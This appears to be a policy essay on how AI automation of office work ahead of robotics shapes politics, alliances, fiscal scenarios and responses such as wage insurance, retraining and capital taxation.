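The idea that automating office work first will give AI politics more force rests on the political influence of the workers harmed. *AI will affect better-paid workers*, an older Brookings commentary, cites evidence that the American political system responds more to economic elites than to average citizens. It therefore suggests there is some value in a threat that also reaches affluent workers, since it might widen support for helping everyone whom automation harms.

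Professionals are also good at making themselves heard. An opinion essay in UnHerd (2026) argues that journalists, lawyers and policy staff help decide what the public regards as legitimate, so politics could quickly become volatile if they lost faith in the system. GZERO Media's *How AI will roil politics even if it creates more jobs* imagines a movement like Occupy Wall Street led by Wall Street. In an early sign of such organisation, Guardrails Alliance, one of the two groups that targeted candidates, draws its support from AI-industry employees and unions of teachers and professors.

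But affluent people are on both sides. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. If policy follows the wishes of the rich, it will also follow the wishes of people who profit from automation. Office workers who lose their salaries become less affluent, while the owners of AI companies may become richer.

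The people AI has affected first aren't affluent yet. Employers have mainly stopped hiring beginners, who tend to have less money and fewer contacts than established professionals. Their parents may have both and could lobby for them, but that is conjecture. The claim about affluent victims will be easier to test if established professionals start losing work in large numbers.

When firms hire fewer graduates because of AI, there is also no obvious group to help, because nobody knows which graduates they would otherwise have hired. Mamo acknowledged that even with layoffs it is difficult to tell when automation was responsible.

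Other voters may feel little sympathy for well-paid workers. The Brookings commentary argues that these workers need less help because they usually have degrees, wide professional networks and more training from their employers. The UnHerd essay says elites told displaced factory workers to "learn to code", and some of those workers may see no reason to defend the people who gave that advice. This is a plausible guess, but the polls above don't measure these feelings.

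### Which groups might join forces?

Office and manual workers could ally against AI companies. Mamo met younger union members in Michigan who feared for their new careers, and Persily hears similar worries from Stanford students, including skilled programmers. Manual workers worry about machines too. A 58-year-old Minnesota truck driver told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks (Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

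Politicians who agree on little else have also found common ground on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist, has called for a moratorium on new data centres, while Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, proposed letting local governments block them. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) pairs Sanders with Trump's former strategist. The ballot results suggest that their voters can agree as well, at least about data centres. The evidence of agreement on jobs is much weaker and comes mostly from a few conversations. People who oppose the same data centre may still want different plans for displaced workers.

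Manual workers could instead side with the companies that build AI infrastructure, as building unions have generally done, because construction needs people while robots lag. Mamo opposes a national ban on data centres because some places want the investment. Restrictions could also hurt these workers badly. According to Hashim, Goldman Sachs warned after the election that temporary moratoria might affect about 45% of planned growth in American data-centre capacity.

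There are too few building workers to sustain such an alliance alone, though. Goldman estimates 319,000 extra construction jobs, about one in 500 American jobs, while a data centre that raises bills affects every household on the local grid. Even in Ohio, voters sided with the opponents. Politicians who had welcomed the industry noticed the opposition. According to Mamo, both Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, and Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, became more sceptical as the election approached.

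A third possibility is a split by age. Young people have the most to lose if entry-level office jobs disappear, and both Quinnipiac and AP-NORC found them more worried than older people. But polls on the pace of AI conflict. In January, Fox found that people over 65 were more likely than those under 30 to say AI was moving too fast. At the end of May, YouGov found that 28% of adults under 45 thought the pace was about right, compared with 18% of older adults. In September, AP-NORC found the opposite, with more concern among people under 30 than among those aged 60 and over.

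Young people may have become more worried during the year, or the difference may be noise, since each age group in a poll of 2,140 people contains only a few hundred. Another possibility is that older people dislike the speed of change while younger people fear for their careers. In that case both groups would want restrictions, and age wouldn't divide them much.

Any of these alliances could also divide a party. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) note in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that very different kinds of Democrats won in November, with little consensus on AI. They expect these Democrats to split under pressure to produce results.

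### What are the parties proposing?

Most proposals so far deal with dangerous models or data centres. In December 2025 the Trump administration ordered lawsuits and funding cuts against states that regulate AI. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would set national rules for the most advanced AI. Trahan argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver protections.

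Hashim expects Congress to pass a stronger law within months, with tough safety standards and mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. Democrats would need four or five Republican senators to reach the Senate's 60-vote threshold, and then Trump's signature. Hashim also thinks strict liability for developers or data-centre moratoria might be possible. None of these measures would replace the salary of an accountant who lost their job to AI, although a moratorium could slow office automation by limiting the supply of computing power.

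When Newsweek's moderator asked Mamo how policymakers could respond to workers' fears, he said there was no "robust policy response" yet. He mentioned training and possible rules on AI-related layoffs. Nick Penniman, who runs the reform group Issue One, doubted that proposed universal basic income payments would be large enough.

The European Union's AI Act treats software that selects job applicants or evaluates staff as high-risk, but its rules for such software don't help workers whom AI replaces. In South Korea, the Hyundai deal that protected production workers came from a strike rather than a law.

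The order in which jobs are automated affects which of these ideas could work. The UnHerd essay predicts pressure on governments to tax "robot labour", but a tax on physical robots would raise nothing from software that drafts contracts. A rule on layoffs would also miss much of the job losses. If a tenth of a firm's 100 office staff leave each year and the firm stops replacing them, it will have about 73 after three years without laying anyone off.

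The Brookings commentary proposed a more general scheme called Universal Basic Adjustment, which would give all displaced workers career advice, training and income support. Officials therefore wouldn't have to work out whether AI caused each job loss. But graduates who have never had a job wouldn't count as displaced, so the scheme would need wider rules to reach the people AI seems to have affected first.

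## What could happen when robots catch up?

Robots could catch up so slowly that displaced office workers have time to move into manual jobs. They could arrive just after many people have retrained for a trade. Or they could fill factories and warehouses while people still do the work in homes and on building sites. Governments choosing policies now don't know which of these outcomes to prepare for.

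### Robots arrive slowly

If robots stayed unreliable or expensive for another 20 years, employment would shift towards care, building, cooking and repairs, mostly because older office workers would retire and young people would choose other careers. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) point out in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* that, for this reason, a gradual fall in demand for a skill causes fewer layoffs than a sudden one.

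Pay for manual work would probably rise at first and might later fall back as more workers entered. Workers in licensed trades would keep their gains for longer. About 24% of American workers hold a certificate or licence, according to the economic policy framework Anthropic published in June 2026. The main political fight would probably be over how easy it should be to enter these trades.

Governments would keep most of their revenue because people would still earn wages. They would lose some, however. Where tax rates rise with income, an accountant on $90,000 who becomes a care worker on $40,000 pays far less than half as much income tax.

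### Robots arrive just after people retrain

Someone might leave marketing at 45 and train for two years as an electrician. If robots learn to wire houses three years after that, that person loses a second career at 50.

Employers might first stop taking on apprentices, much as offices have stopped hiring beginners. Recently retrained workers would be vulnerable too, because they would have the least experience. Mass layoffs probably wouldn't come first, because manufacturers would need years to build enough robots.

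As wages shrank, more income would go to the owners of AI and robots, and governments tax that income less than wages. In one of Dynan and colleagues' scenarios, AI raises productivity growth by a percentage point a year, the workforce ends up 6% smaller, and all the extra income goes to capital owners in the richest fifth of households. They assume a tax rate of about 15% on this income, compared with 25.9% on that group's income overall. After 30 years, US government debt is lower than in official projections by 49% of GDP. It would have been lower by 94% of GDP if the extra income had gone to both wages and capital within that fifth, so the shift to capital removes about half of the benefit to the budget.

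The order of automation also affects tax revenue. Well-paid office workers pay high tax rates, so the government loses a lot of revenue when AI replaces one of them. A low-paid worker's income tax rate may be no higher than the rate on capital, so the government would lose much less per job if robots replaced cleaners.

Some people who lost work and followed official advice on what to do next would lose work again. Office and manual workers would share a grievance, and building unions would lose their main reason to support data centres. Strikes would be losing their power at the same time, so these workers would have to rely more on voting.

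### Robots stay in factories and warehouses

Robots could spread through factories and warehouses, which have flat floors, known objects and room for safety fences, but stall in homes and on building sites, where every site is different. Warehouse and factory workers would then join former office staff in looking for work in care, cleaning and construction.

As machines made goods and software cheaper, care and repairs would become more expensive by comparison, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. This would tend to raise wages in those jobs, but newcomers crowding into them would push wages down.

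Governments pay for much of the work that would stay human, such as nursing and teaching. To hire more people for it, they would have to collect more revenue from AI companies and automated factories. Anthropic suggests spending part of any AI surplus this way, since many of these fields are already short of staff.

Job losses would be heaviest in towns that depend on a warehouse or a plant. Earlier robots increased support for Trump and the European radical right in similar places, so politicians like them might gain from anger over the new losses.

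### Will the early years mislead governments?

In *AI & Jobs*, a series of essays on AI policy, Anton Leicht expects automation to come in two phases. In the first, AI does some tasks better than people, but people still have to manage it and do the rest. Cheaper services attract more customers, and displaced workers find other jobs, as they did after earlier inventions.

The second phase begins when AI can do whole jobs without people in so many fields that displaced workers can find few other jobs. Employers would then hire a person only where that was cheaper than using AI. AI would keep getting cheaper, while wages can fall only so far before people can't live on them. Leicht guesses that about five years might separate the phases, partly because AI has difficulty with the physical world.

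Help with changing jobs works only if there are other jobs to move into, so it can't be enough in the second phase. Leicht still favours such measures, because they reduce suffering and keep politics calm enough for deeper reform later. He worries more that while employment holds up, people who warned of general displacement will seem to have been wrong, just when governments most need to prepare for it.

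Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, may already have this problem. In May 2025 he said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Fortune (2026) reports that he has since changed his framing considerably. The forecast could still come true by 2030, but politicians may have stopped listening by then.

Anthropic's framework goes further than Leicht and warns that some early measures could do harm. If demand for labour fell permanently, policies that tie income more closely to having a job would make it harder to support people without one.

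One reply to Leicht is that the second phase may never come. The Carnegie Endowment describes an "excited" camp that expects the wealth AI creates to increase demand for human-centred work. Dynan and colleagues cite research showing that output per person has grown at a fairly steady rate for 150 years, whatever technologies arrived. But none of those technologies could do most mental work, so the record is weak evidence about a technology that might.

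Another reply is that, because robots lag, the phases needn't reach the whole country at once. A translator may have no similar work left while a roofer's job has barely changed. National employment could look normal throughout, and no single date would separate the phases.

Governments would therefore learn more from watching occupations and age groups separately. Kording and Marinescu suggest one early warning, a fall in the share of workers in intelligence jobs. In their model, automation can't lower pay without such a fall, although the fall doesn't always lower pay. (Their op-ed mistakenly refers to a rise.) If white-collar jobs are a fair stand-in for intelligence jobs, the recent fall in American white-collar employment already meets this condition.

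### Do governments need people who work?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states depend on citizens for labour, taxes and military service, and that this dependence gives governments a reason to treat people well, protecting them at least as much as elections do. States that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to fund schools and extend political rights. Governments that live on oil revenue need the public's consent less, and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. Kulveit and colleagues fear that taxes on AI profits could have the same effect. They add that automated forces might never refuse orders, as police officers and soldiers can.

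The robot lag would preserve some of these checks longer than others. As long as only people can repair power lines and nurse the sick, a general strike would hurt any government. Based on the production estimates given earlier, that could remain true until 2040 or later.

Governments could stop depending on workers' taxes much sooner than they stop depending on their labor. In Kording and Marinescu's baseline, workers end up with a small share of income even though everyone still has a job. A government would then still need people for physical work but could raise most of its money from the owners of capital.

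The check that soldiers and police place on a government may also weaken early. Reading messages and matching faces are digital tasks, and an armed drone needs to fly and aim but doesn't need to grasp anything. People would still load and repair the drones and make arrests, but a government could keep a small, well-paid group loyal more easily than a large army. The United States has roughly two million soldiers and police officers, so replacing them would take far fewer robots than replacing its manual workers.

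Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the robot-factory growth estimates described earlier, disputes how much would follow from this. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that people would still own capital after wages disappeared, and that governments could tax any income AI systems earned at more than 50%. He thinks a few owners, executives and officials ending up with power is more likely than everyone losing it. Because the process would be gradual, he would leave most of the response until the problems are clearer.

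Owning shares and collecting taxes both require a state that enforces the rules, and people without wages have little to fall back on if the state stops enforcing them. Workers can still strike while robots lag, so they could probably win lasting protections more easily now than after robots catch up.

In a later essay, Leicht argues that habit and shared values would keep institutions going for a while after workers lose their bargaining power. He expects institutions to decay once the few who still matter economically no longer share the experience of work with everyone else. His example is that the United States cut foreign aid even though it was a small expense with large reported benefits. But welfare and charity grew over a long period, even as armies became smaller and more technical, and Norway, a democracy before it found oil, has remained one.

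Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out conflict. They include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it, such as people organising as they lose influence. November's votes against data centres support the objection, since voters acted long before most of them had lost anything to AI. But people who oppose a building that raises electricity bills may not oppose changes that are harder to see.

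### Which policies does the delay help?

#### Slowing automation and building more

Körding and Marinescu propose slowing the spread of AI and investing in physical capital, so that people moving into manual work have the buildings and equipment they need. In Penn Today, Marinescu gives coffee shops and restaurants as examples of what a country would need if most virtual jobs disappeared. Both accept that slowing automation would reduce economic growth. Anthropic, which sells AI, would support rules on how fast AI can displace workers if unemployment reached about 10%, provided the rules applied to every firm. A company that slowed down alone would lose customers to its competitors.

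Slowing office automation could also backfire. If a government delayed it by five years but robots kept improving, displaced office workers would move into the trades just as robots began doing that work. The policy works best if it also slows robotics, or if the country uses the extra time to build.

New buildings and equipment would stay useful after robots arrived. But the effect on wages might be brief if robots mainly lack good software, as a reader of Kording's post objected. Much of the gain would also go to the owners of the equipment.

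#### Protecting in-person services

Körding and Marinescu also warn against policies that make virtual services perfect substitutes for in-person ones, because such policies would raise output but lower pay. They suggest that governments might require human labour in some parts of the economy. A tax on virtual substitutes, such as AI tutoring, would also protect in-person work. The main objection is that the tax would raise the price of AI tutoring for families who could never afford a human tutor. It would also stop protecting workers once robots could provide the service in person.

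#### Wage insurance

Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one. The United States offered it to workers aged 50 and over who had lost jobs to foreign trade. They received half the difference in pay for up to two years, so someone whose pay fell from $45,000 to $35,000 would get $5,000 a year. Dynan and colleagues cite research showing that eligibility substantially raised employment and earnings in the short run. According to Anthropic, American evidence suggests that the scheme pays for itself through lower unemployment benefits and higher tax receipts, but results from Canada and Germany were less encouraging. The American programme has lapsed, and nobody laid off after June 2022 can claim.

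This policy suits a long delay, when displaced workers can find other jobs. Critics call it unfair because two people doing the same work for the same wage would receive different amounts if one used to earn more. It also doesn't help graduates who have never had a job. For them, Anthropic proposes monthly payments after a documented job search, but only once unemployment is near 10%.

#### Retraining

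Government retraining in the United States has a mixed record. Dynan and colleagues report that the most effective programmes screen applicants, teach skills local employers need and support people while they study, and have produced large and lasting gains in earnings. A programme for workers displaced by trade also raised earnings over the following decade, though the yearly gain shrank towards the end.

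The robot lag makes the length of a training course important. Suppose a two-year course costs $100,000 in fees and lost earnings and then raises pay by $15,000 a year, while a three-month course costs $12,000 and raises pay by $6,000 a year. Both raises end when robots take over the work.

| Robots arrive after | Net gain from two-year course | Net gain from three-month course |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | −$85,000 | $4,500 |
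| 5 years | −$55,000 | $16,500 |
| 10 years | $20,000 | $46,500 |
| 20 years | $170,000 | $106,500 |

The long course is the better choice only if robots take about 13 years or more to catch up. If the state paid for the course, it would bear much of the risk that they catch up sooner, instead of the student.

The subject people train in also matters. The Stimson Center's *AI and Jobs* (2025) recommends preparing for a wave of office job losses by teaching more people science and technology skills. That advice looks risky now that AI is improving fastest in software and mathematics.

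#### Taxing capital and computing

Rich countries raise most of their revenue from labour income, which AI could shrink just when governments need more money to support people. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) propose shifting taxation away from labour, but think some taxes would do harm if introduced too early. They distinguish between taxing the services AI provides to consumers and taxing the capital firms use in production, because taxing that capital discourages investment. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, they propose taxing autonomous AI systems directly only once those systems produce most economic value and use up a growing share of resources.

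This objection applies to the taxes on AI use, measured in tokens, that Brookings lists among the proposals of 2026. A second objection is that, while robots lag, a computing tax could hold down the pay of the people it was meant to help, because more AI makes manual work more valuable in Kording and Marinescu's model. The second objection would be much weaker once robots could do that work.

Giving people capital, by contrast, has to begin early so that the money has time to grow. Anthropic proposes investment accounts for every American, funded partly with shares in AI companies. An account that started with $5,000 and grew by 7% a year would hold about $9,800 after ten years and $19,300 after 20. Even the larger sum would replace only a few months of an electrician's pay.
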